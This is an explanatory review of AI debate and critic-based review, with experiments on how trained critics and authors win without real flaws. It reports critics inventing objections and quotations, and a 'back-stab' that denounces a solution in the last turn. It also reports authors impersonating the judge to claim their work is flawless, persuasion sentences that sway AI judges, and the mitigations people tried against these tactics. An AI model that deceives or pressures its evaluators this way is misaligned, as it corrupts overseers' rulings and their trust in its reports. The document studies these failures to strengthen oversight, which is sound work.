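# Manipulative Critics in Adversarial Review: Payoffs, Ties and Checks on False Objections

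## Author, critic and judge: how adversarial review works

Adversarial review divides the job of checking work among three parties. An author submits work, such as a proof, a program or a research paper. A critic looks for flaws in it and argues that they are real. A judge, who may know less than either, reads the exchange and rules. Courts and academic journals have long used versions of this with people in all three roles. AI safety researchers now use AI models as author and critic, and a person or a weaker model as judge. Their papers often call the author the proposer, generator, prover or "Alice", and the critic "Bob".

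An objection is a critic's claim that the work contains a particular flaw. The judge can uphold it, overrule it or leave it undecided. A critic that finds nothing wrong can pass, which means reporting no flaw. An objection is spurious if the flaw does not exist or does not matter to the result. A critic rewarded according to the judge's rulings gets as much for a spurious objection as for a sound one if the judge upholds both.

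### Why a judge would want a critic

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human supervisor can do with them. A person can demonstrate some tasks. In a second group, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In a third group, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example of the third group, an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices with several defensible options, and some requirements go unstated. For example, nobody tells it not to compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished paper and code hard to grade directly.

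In *Writeup*, an account of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist would probably give lazy and incorrect answers. To address this problem, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the debate proposal, suggests having the same AI or another one point out the flaws. A judge who could never have found a flaw may still be able to tell which side has the better argument, much as a jury does when expert witnesses disagree.

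In the 2018 proposal, two AI agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human picks the winner. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," because a liar has to defend every part of a false case while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, to a judge who can do little more than add and test one number at a time. She must also state the count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one half-count is false too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. About thirty halvings reduce a dispute over every number up to a billion to a dispute over a single number, which the judge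 can test.

Irving and colleagues treated whether the claim holds outside arithmetic as an empirical question. In their first test, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing them, each having declared its digit in advance. But neither agent could lie about a pixel, whereas a critic writing prose about a program can make false statements about it.

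Li and colleagues later proved that, for one class of problems, honest play is the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does. In their example, Alice claims that most published papers on a topic, two thirds of them, support her assumption. If the majority claim is false, at most half of the papers support her, so she has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from her two thirds and hits a misreported paper with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. Ten such picks expose her at least about 94% of the time. Had she claimed 50 papers out of 99, one misreported paper could overturn her conclusion and Bob would have to check all 50, so the protocol lets Bob win by showing that her case is that fragile. The guarantee therefore covers arguments that still hold despite a few local errors, and is of little use for a program in which an error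 in any one of several hundred lines can ruin the result.

Experiments with people give the 2018 hope some support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had non-experts read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technical developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Weaker AI models improved less reliably as judges. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that chance could explain. The debaters had not been trained to win debates, so these figures don't measure how judges perform against debaters optimised to persuade them.

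### The order of play

The 2018 game is symmetrical, with two agents and two answers. Much of the recent work uses a lopsided version with one author and one critic, and the play runs as follows:

1. The author submits the work.
2. The critic reads it and objects, or passes.
3. In some versions, the author writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and rules.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) labels the variants by who speaks: A for the author alone, AB when a critic responds, and ABA when the author then rebuts the critic. In the AB form the critic has the last word, so the author cannot answer a spurious objection. The evidence that rebuttals help is mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the rebuttals from their debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and saw no measurable change in the judge's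 performance. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, found that a rebuttal round improved the author's accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

Protocols also differ in how free the critic is to agree with the author. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree, and both players can win. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, but the critic's reward still rose only when the author's fell. Such an instruction conflicts with the reward, and training optimizes the critic for the reward.

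### Reaching a verdict and producing a training reward

Review has two uses. In one, the judge's ruling settles a practical question, such as whether a company should release a program. In the other, the ruling becomes a score for training the author, the critic or both. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

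Best-of-N selection approximates training with less compute. The model makes N attempts and the experimenter keeps the one that the judge scores highest, leaving the model unchanged. Arcadia Alignment drew 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques per solution, then simulated stronger or weaker selection separately for solutions and critiques. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selecting question by question can miss a trick that a critic in real training would learn once and then use everywhere.

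A review meant to produce a verdict should be measured by how often the judge rules correctly. Arcadia Alignment argues that a review used for training should instead be measured by how often the author is right after training ends, since the author will often work later with no critic or judge present. Training also makes any weakness in the judge matter more. A critic in a single review gets one try at finding a phrase that sways the judge, while a training run makes thousands of tries and reinforces whatever worked. Kenton and colleagues kept the judge frozen throughout their experiments, so any weakness it had at the start remained. Critics trained to win do learn judge hacking, which means raising their reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

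To measure what a critic adds, experimenters compare review with consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser and no critic. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced a version in which the adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. This is a deliberate worst case of training on human feedback, where a non-expert also deals with a single expert of unknown reliability. Elasky and colleagues use a milder form, open consultancy, in which the adviser defends its own answer. In the human experiments of Carro and colleagues, consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

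Most of these games are constant-sum, meaning the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. In a zero-sum game, that total is zero. Kenton and colleagues poll their judge eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes favour the author, the author receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both are honest. But nobody has an independent measure of honesty on which to base that reward, so the two agents could collude on lies that sound consistent. Making them rivals guards against this, but it also means the critic gains whenever the author loses, whether or not the loss is deserved.

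A judge can err by accepting flawed work (false acceptance) or rejecting correct work (false rejection). Elasky and colleagues regard false acceptance as more damaging in training, because it teaches the author that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. A critic helped in three of their five model pairings, where it cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections roughly unchanged. Treating false acceptance as the worse error makes sense when only the author learns, but if the critic also learns under constant-sum payoffs, each false rejection also gives the critic the full reward for the objection that caused it.

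### Three ways to win without a real flaw

Suppose an author submits a correct 400-line program that moves money between bank accounts. The program handles many transfers at once and passes its tests. The critic alleges a rare timing bug in which two transfers update the same account at nearly the same time, one overwrites the other, and money disappears. The critic gives no case that triggers the alleged bug.

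The judge can read all 400 lines and still be unable to tell whether the critic is right. Two transfers of twenty steps each can interleave in about 138 billion orders, and the critic says that only a handful of them go wrong. A critic whose reward depends on the program's rejection risks little by raising such an objection. Irving and colleagues pointed out that in any game where only winning counts, a player who is behind has reason to take wild chances, and a critic reviewing correct work starts out behind.

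A critic is manipulative when it wins by methods that would work equally well if the flaw it alleges did not exist. These methods fall into three groups, though a critic can use all three in a single objection.

Intimidation is the use of language that is harsh, certain or threatening. The critic writes that the program is dangerously broken, that no competent engineer would approve it, and that whoever does will be responsible for the losses. None of this bears on whether two transfers can collide, but it makes the judge feel that ruling for the author is risky.

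Persuasion tricks make a weak case look strong. The critic might invent a sentence from the database manual, overwhelm the judge with pages of minor complaints, or claim that leading security experts reject the design. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) lists seven techniques for swaying AI judges: flattery, reciprocity, pity, and appeals to consistency, majority opinion, authority and shared identity. In early versions of the experiments behind *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the AI judge accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones until the researchers rewrote its instructions to stress the difference. Human debaters used subtler tricks when Barnes and colleagues had them argue over physics puzzles. The dishonest ones dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with new questions to take control of the discussion.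 Smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still could not reliably find the right answer.

Unfalsifiable claims, such as "there is a subtle flaw somewhere", are the hardest for a conscientious judge to handle. If the author runs the program a million times without an error, the critic can reply that the bug is rarer than that. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe a long argument that one side insists contains an error, though it cannot locate the error. Every step the judge checks turns out fine. The judge would see this if the argument were sound, and would almost always see it if the argument were obfuscated, meaning that it contains an error neither the opponent nor the judge can find with reasonable effort.

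### The same objection when the bug is real

In a second version of the program, the only change is that the author has left out a lock, the instruction that makes one transfer wait for another. As a result, money vanishes in about one of every ten million transfers. A second critic has read the code closely and suspects this, but it cannot reproduce the failure on demand. It submits the same objection as the first critic, word for word.

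If the judge can find nothing that distinguishes the two programs, any rule it uses must treat the two exchanges the same way. Suppose it upholds such objections with probability *u*. The probability of false rejection is then *u* for the correct program, and the probability of false acceptance is 1 − *u* for the flawed one. These always add up to one, so being stricter with critics lowers the first probability and raises the second by the same amount.

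Only the second critic has a reason for its suspicion, though the text of the objection doesn't show this. With more time or better tools, it might turn that suspicion into a failing test, which the first critic could never do. A protocol that reveals this difference can do better than the calculation above allows, but one that treats both critics alike cannot. Suppose the judge overrules every objection that comes without a failing case and penalizes the critic for making it. The first critic stops inventing timing bugs, but the second has no failing case either, so it raises no objection and the program goes into service without its lock.

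## What critics learn when they are trained to win

In the bank example, the first critic invents a timing bug because there is no penalty for doing so. A trained critic can learn to do the same without planning to, since training reinforces whatever the judge upholds. In 2026, several groups of researchers trained or selected critics this way and then read what the critics wrote.

Earlier work could not show how a critic behaves when the author is right. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used self-play, in which a model learns by competing against copies of itself, on questions about long texts. AI judges answered more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. Training a lone adviser to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy in the same way. But the experimenters assigned each debater an answer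 to defend, and half the time that answer was wrong. In the 2026 experiments, the author chooses its own solution and the critic responds to it. If the solution is correct, the critic can either concede and lose or make up an objection.

### Harsh objections and the "back-stab"

Kenton and colleagues cite one of these experiments as concurrent with their own. In it, Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was trained as both author and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta that was not updated during training. In the short version of the game, the author submitted a solution and the critic replied. The longer version added a rebuttal from the author and a final statement from the critic, so the critic spoke last in both.

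For comparison, the researchers trained one author with no critic, expecting it to do worst, and rewarded another for matching the known answers, expecting it to do best. Accuracy on unseen problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate versions finished between the two comparison runs, as expected.

After the first 50 training steps of the longer game, the judge's rulings agreed with the truth far less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete and below the standard of a proof. In the longer game, the critic also learned what the researchers call a back-stab, which is to open by saying that the solution appears correct and then denounce it as "INCORRECT" in the final statement, when the author can no longer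 reply.

In repeated runs, Qwen3-30B itself was the judge. At the start of training, it could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. It too began to reject correct solutions, though more slowly and less often than Llama did. So a critic can still mislead a judge that is good at grading solutions, once it has had time to train against that judge.

The author kept improving even though its correct solutions kept losing, probably because of how the training computes its scores. The author makes eight attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose harsh objections cut the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct solutions and from 40% to 5% for wrong ones. Correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones, so the training still favours them. Arcadia Alignment makes the more general point that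 a judge's rulings only have to be informative on average for the author to learn from them.

This tolerance has a limit. If the judge accepts even correct solutions only 5% of the time, every attempt will score zero in at least 66% of the groups of eight, and the author will learn nothing from those problems.

The researchers attribute the spurious objections to the critic gaining only by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, with no reward for honesty, and to its speaking after the author has finished. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the author can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They tried neither in these runs and are unsure whether such patches would produce a sound game or a series of subtler failures.

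The author's gain over the no-critic run is tentative, because the accuracy figures come from a single random seed and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the no-critic prompts. The finding about the critic's behaviour is better supported, because the same pattern appeared with both judges.

### One model in both roles before a Gemini judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more capable models and harder problems, similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both author and critic. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

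Without a critic, the author manipulated the judge by writing passages in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic that declared its solution flawless. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonations when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. One problem asked for the number of orders in which a secretary could type the letters left over after lunch. The author answered 128 because it assumed that the last letter arrives before any of the others are typed, and it added that "Bob can't find flaws". The judge agreed, although the correct answer is 704. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

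Adding a critic changed this. The team compared the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on unseen problems:

| Training reward for the author | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Match with the true answer | 77.3% |

The critic thus recovered two percentage points, about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on true answers. The team puts the probability that debate's peak really is higher at 99.9%, but concedes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

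The more important difference appeared after the peak. Without a critic, the author's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. The team could see the peak only because it had an answer key, which it kept out of the training. Someone training a model to do open-ended research would have no such key and would not know when to stop. The more stable training was also slower, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the author.

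### What the word limit changed

Those results depend on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every case. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary of the work that the author's accuracy collapsed.

The judge favored long critiques, and each time a padded critique won a vote, training made padding more likely. The critic also read the solution first, so it could fit its attack to that solution, while the author had to write something that would survive any attack. Once the critic won nearly every time, correct and incorrect solutions both scored close to zero, which left the author with little to learn from.

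The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty proportional to any excess. The limit applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game again, though the author's accuracy held steady.

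Under the limits, the critic learned two ways of arguing. It pointed to steps that the author really had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled with the wording of the problem, for instance by objecting that it did not specify whether the numbers were real or complex.

The best short critiques were very useful. One problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The author found a lower bound for their sum and calculated the answer as if the sum could equal that bound. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers reach it, and the judge ruled against the author. In another case, the author correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence and separately checked the case where the first term is zero. The critic called this check contradictory, but the judge worked through the algebra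 and overruled the objection.

Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right. Late in training it rarely did, even though the team had prompted it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct work. The team also tried prompting critics for the strongest evidence against every solution, and critics trained under the two prompts ended up behaving alike. The reward explains this. Suppose a solution is correct and all eight of the judge's votes would go to the author if the critic confirmed it. An honest critic receives 0, while a critic that quibbles about complex numbers and turns one vote receives 0.125. The quibble almost never wins a majority, but training still reinforces it because it earns more than honesty does.

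Training overrode instructions to misbehave when following them lost votes. The team told some authors to give wrong answers, but training soon made them ignore the prompt and solve the problems, probably because that was an easier way to win votes. The team also told some critics to mislead a judge that it had deliberately weakened. These critics reported arithmetic errors that did not exist, and training did not correct this because the judge kept believing them.

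The DeepMind team argues that a lying critic is little cause for concern in training, because the team plans to discard the critic and deploy only the author's first answer. It compares the critic to a zealous defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. A solution that survives such an attack is more likely to be sound. Even so, the transcripts disappointed the team because, alongside real criticism, they contained capital letters, bold type and demands that the judge rule against a supposedly "irrefutable" flaw.

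The attorney argument is reasonable for training, except that the author and the critic shared a single set of weights, so the model that the team would deploy had also practised bluffing. The experiments measured answers to mathematics problems and do not show whether the habit spreads. The argument does not justify unfair attacks when the review exists to produce a verdict, because a company that wrongly rejects a working program gains nothing from the chance that those attacks might make future authors more careful.

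### A weakened judge and the return of bluffing

Kenton and colleagues wanted to see what happens when the judge cannot solve the problems alone, so they turned off its step-by-step reasoning and kept its responses under fifty words. The critics still had a word limit, but most of their objections were now bluffs, and the judge was easily swayed. The critics made up quotations from the author's solution or falsely claimed that the author had misread the question. The valid objections were usually about copying mistakes.

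Letting the author rebut the critic repaired much of the damage. Without a rebuttal, the weakened judge's rulings drifted from the truth faster than the normal judge's. A rebuttal slowed the drift to about the normal judge's rate, though the rulings started out less accurate. It also brought the author's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

In one transcript, the author had correctly solved an equation in which two numbers are raised to each other's powers. The critic named no error but told the judge to look very carefully at a derivative in the solution, a way to cast doubt without saying anything false. The author replied that the derivative was standard and restated it, and the judge ruled for the author in a few sentences.

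The rebuttals were not much more restrained than the critiques. The author used capital letters and accused the critic of misrepresentation. Kenton and colleagues regard the result as only tentative evidence for extra turns. The rebuttal had given no advantage with the normal judge, because that judge was already doing well.

An extra turn probably will not help a judge below some level of ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge's capability was above a certain threshold. The weakened Gemini judge could still compare a quotation with the solution. A judge unable to do that would have to rely on the tone of the two sides.

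### Choosing the strongest critique instead of training for it

Training mixes the effect of having a critic at all with the effect of having one adapted to the judge. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments can separate the two, because the team could select critiques more or less strictly without changing how it selected solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and critiques for 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. The team picked problems that the model solved in at most 60% of attempts. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered with a single word, and the team used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score.

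For each solution, the experimenters worked out the judge's score after the most damaging of, say, ten critiques. They then selected the solution with the best such score.

When the author faced the judge without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems made its solutions win more often but be correct less often. Adding a critic that had only been prompted reversed this. Adding a critic also reduced judge hacking on the formal proofs. But picking the strongest of ten critiques made no measurable difference to the author's accuracy in any of the three domains.

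Despite the average result, stronger selection helped on five of the ten programming problems, because the winning critiques contained a numerical counterexample. On one problem, the author had guessed a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. In a weak critique, the critic claimed that the formula was surely wrong but could not find a case where it failed, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic used a network with a centre and two branches, each one step long, and stated that the true average was 4 while the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate then fell to zero.

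The formula is wrong, but so is the counterexample. The first move always reaches one of the two ends. From there, each try at the other end takes two moves and succeeds half the time, which adds four moves on average, so the true value is 5. The selection had rewarded a confidently stated number that the judge did not check. The conclusion was right anyway, but a critic attacking a correct formula could have miscalculated just as confidently.

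On another faulty program, the critic could not find counterexamples, and stronger selection made the results worse. Even in the highest-scoring critique, the critic worked through a supposed failing case, admitted the program handled it correctly, and then insisted that some larger case could still go wrong.

These experiments cannot rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic, because the estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques. The critics also had to write without private reasoning, to keep costs down. Some raised and withdrew several objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had grown suspicious of them.

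A follow-up analysis posted beneath Arcadia Alignment's report suggests that the extra critiques are better used to average the judge's score. Averaging over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a great deal, and choosing the single most damaging one added little beyond that, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Averaging cancels out the judge's random errors, whereas the most damaging critique may be the one that happened to trigger an error.

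Two other results seem to contradict the finding that an ordinary critic is enough. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that games with a critic that did not learn did no better than having no critic, and neither did games that allowed draws. They concluded that author and critic must train together. Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that critics that learn are more effective than fixed ones in *RLAC*, a method for training a text or code generator against a critic.

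The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Over a long run, an author can learn to get around a critic that never changes, but choosing among ten or twenty drafts applies too little pressure to show this. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that a stronger critic might start to matter once the author begins to exploit the ordinary one. The critic in *RLAC* also has a different incentive, because it is rewarded only if an outside program confirms that the work fails a specific test the critic proposed. Training therefore makes it better at finding flaws, while a critic trained with a judge that is easily misled can get better at alleging flaws whether or not they exist.

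### Why two similar experiments disagree about judge hacking

The Qwen researchers report that debate training made the judge worse. Kenton and colleagues report that it kept the judge accurate. The two set-ups differ in several ways at once:

| | Qwen experiment | Kenton and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems | MATH, largely mastered before training | Harder competition problems |
| Author and critic | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
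| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Longest visible critique | 768 tokens, very roughly 550 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Critic's turns | One or two, always including the last | One, with an author's rebuttal in some runs |

Kenton and colleagues stress the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its problems and judge most of the solutions before training. They suspect that the other team therefore kept the model's reasoning so short to leave some room for improvement.

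An honest critic also has fewer chances to win when the problems are easier. If the author is right on 95% of the problems, a critic that raises only sound objections can win at most 5% of its cases, and training will push it toward other ways to win. At the start of the DeepMind runs, the author was wrong on more than a third of the problems, so a critic could win much more often by finding real errors. As the author improves, there are fewer errors to find, and a critic that began by catching them may have to quibble to keep winning. This is consistent with the DeepMind runs, in which the critic stopped conceding.

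But difficulty and model size don't fully explain the difference. The Gemini critic hacked its judge on the same hard problems when it had no word limit, and it bluffed when it had a limit but faced a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. The word limit is the best-supported explanation, because the same team observed the game with and without it. Nobody has yet run the obvious test, which is to repeat the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit.

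The Qwen author kept improving despite the hacking, while the Gemini author's accuracy collapsed in the runs without a limit. The Qwen team planned runs of about 100 steps, so training may have ended before the judge's rulings became useless.

### Length, the last word and simultaneous statements

A word limit is easy to enforce, and it is the only one of these remedies that has turned a failing training run into a stable one. It stops critics from exploiting the judge's preference for longer arguments. It does not make lying any harder, because an invented quotation fits into 50 words.

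The limit also hurts honest critics more than dishonest ones. A critic can write "Two transfers can overwrite each other and lose money" about any program that handles transfers, and it takes only nine words. A critic that has really found this bug in the bank program with the missing lock needs to say which two transfers collide, when each one reads the balance, in what order they write it back, and why nothing elsewhere in the 400 lines prevents that order. If it has to cut this explanation to 100 words, it may be left with little more than the bare allegation, which looks the same as a bluff.

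Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the risk that their word limit keeps some substantive criticism from the judge, who may then miss subtle flaws. Their data show little sign of this, since the author did about as well with a limit of 50 words as with 150. But an error in competition mathematics is often in a single line, so a critic can state it briefly. The result is weak evidence about software or research papers, where a flaw may depend on several distant parts of the work. A limit for such work should grow with the number of steps an objection has to connect, and nobody has tested such a limit in training.

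Rebuttals let the author expose a bluff and leave the critic free to explain itself. Whether the rebuttal comes last seems to matter. In the DeepMind runs that benefited from a rebuttal, the author had the last word. In the longer Qwen game, the critic spoke again after the rebuttal, and this is where the back-stab appeared.

Giving the author the last word carries the opposite danger, since an author whose work is flawed can explain away a sound objection. Something like this may have happened with Arcadia Alignment's formal proofs, where the rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the author win considerably more often. A closing rebuttal therefore suits cases where false rejection is the main problem and the judge can check the author's reply against the work.

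Carro and colleagues used simultaneous statements throughout their debates so that neither side would have the advantage of replying last, since earlier research had found that judges can favour the second speaker. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 100 words and could see only the previous rounds. The experimenters then swapped the order in which the two arguments appeared. The human judges' gains came with debaters that had not been trained to win, so they do not show how well the format would work against a critic that had learned the back-stab.

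Having the critic and the author write their final statements at the same time might not be enough on its own. If the critic saves its accusation for its final statement, the author still cannot answer it, because the author does not know what it will be. The judge would also have to ignore any flaw first raised there. A critic that had opened by calling the solution correct would then have no objection left for the judge to consider.

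## How judges yield to pressure, and how to check the critic

A word limit or a right of reply restrains the critic, but the verdict still depends on whether the judge works through each claim. A judge that instead adopts a confident speaker's conclusion will uphold false objections under almost any order of play. Several experiments measure how often AI judges do this, and a few developers have begun to check the critic's objections separately.

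### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

*Can You Trick the Grader?* measured how much seven persuasion techniques change an AI judge's scores. The researchers took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics test sets and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. Fourteen AI judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive sentence. To appeal to consistency, the researchers told the judge that its past assessments had favoured this kind of reasoning. To appeal to reciprocity, they mentioned the effort behind the solution and asked the judge to reflect it in the score. Since every solution was wrong, any rise in the score was a step towards false acceptance.

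The main results cover four of the judges, which gives 24 combinations of judge and test set for each technique:

| Technique | Combinations in which the score rose | Average rise in those combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocity | 23 of 24 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | 22 | 3.55% |
| Identity | 20 | 2.33% |
| Authority | 18 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.89% |

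These shifts are small. The largest was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5's score from 3.88 to 4.19 on one test set. The averages also leave out every case in which persuasion backfired. GPT-4o's score rose in only 14 of its 42 combinations, and across all 42 it fell by about 0.7% on average. Telling GPT-4o that most people agreed with the solution lowered its score on all six test sets.

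The researchers conclude that every judge is vulnerable, which is true in the sense that at least one technique worked on each. One is enough for a critic in training, because it would soon drop the techniques that backfire and keep the one or two that work on its judge.

Combining techniques made them stronger. An appeal to consistency alone raised the scores that one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave by 1.6% to 3.4%, and adding an appeal to identity raised them by 5.8% to 10.6%. When the same judge compared pairs of solutions, an appeal to consistency in one of them raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, almost entirely by turning ties into wins.

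Neither defence the team tried was reliable. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution weakened appeals to consistency and pity but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step before scoring tended to make it yield more, because it worked the persuasive sentence into its justification. Larger judges weren't consistently safer either. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters yielded more often than the version with 8 billion.

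The judges in this experiment are several generations old, and the persuasion always favoured the author. The experiment did not test the reverse case, in which a critic would use similar sentences to lower the score of correct work.

### Same case, different advocate

A mathematics solution has a correct grade, so any effect of flattery on the grade is an error, but many reviews have no agreed answer to compare the ruling with. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) designed a test for that situation, using 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. AI advocates of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides. The researchers then gave AI judges the same facts with arguments from different advocates and measured how much the rulings changed.

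Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge should sometimes change its ruling, since never doing so means it has prejudged the case, but that a judge who always does so lets the better advocate decide. The test is easier to interpret when only the wording of the objection changes. To check whether tone sways the judge, an operator could show it the bank program twice, once with a plain statement of the alleged timing bug and once with the same allegation in capital letters and a warning about liability, and compare the rulings.

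Suttle and Lillis also review earlier studies, which found that larger models and models that reason step by step are harder to persuade. This conflicts with the results on mathematics graders. But most of the earlier studies had a single persuader, while a judge in adversarial review hears two parties who want opposite rulings.

### Giving up a correct answer

An experimenter has to record the judge's answer before the exchange to find out whether a critic talked the judge out of a correct answer, and Carro and colleagues did this. The change in accuracy is the share of answers the judge changed from wrong to right minus the share it changed from right to wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points, so it abandoned correct answers on at least 6.3% of the questions. If it also corrected wrong answers on 5% of them, for example, it abandoned correct answers on 11.3%.

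A judge that starts out mostly right has much more to lose than to gain from changing its mind. Sonnet 4 starts at 85.3% accuracy, so it must give up wrong answers almost six times as readily as right ones to keep its accuracy from falling. An honest and able critic can produce that ratio, but a critic that attacks right and wrong answers with equal force makes it hard to reach.

Carro and colleagues also found that judges who began with low confidence gained more from debate. It could therefore be reasonable to require stronger evidence before a confident judge reverses its decision. But the fall in Sonnet 4's accuracy was not quite statistically significant, and the experiment used two debaters. Better evidence on how judges treat a single critic comes from work on programs, puzzles and mathematics.

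### When a critic improves the rulings

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the answers did as well as or better than judges in either setup. When both debaters were wrong, judges still tended to endorse a plausible argument.

Their later experiments with Goyal went better. A stronger model wrote the solution, another copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model, usually from the same family, judged. In a June update, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics to the original programming problems and visual puzzles.

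They score judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For wrong solutions, F1 combines the share that the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. A second F1 does the same for correct solutions and acceptances, and macro-F1 averages the two. The table's last column gives the change in ordinary accuracy between consultancy and debate, in percentage points.

| Task | Author and critic / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy change |
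| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
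| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 |

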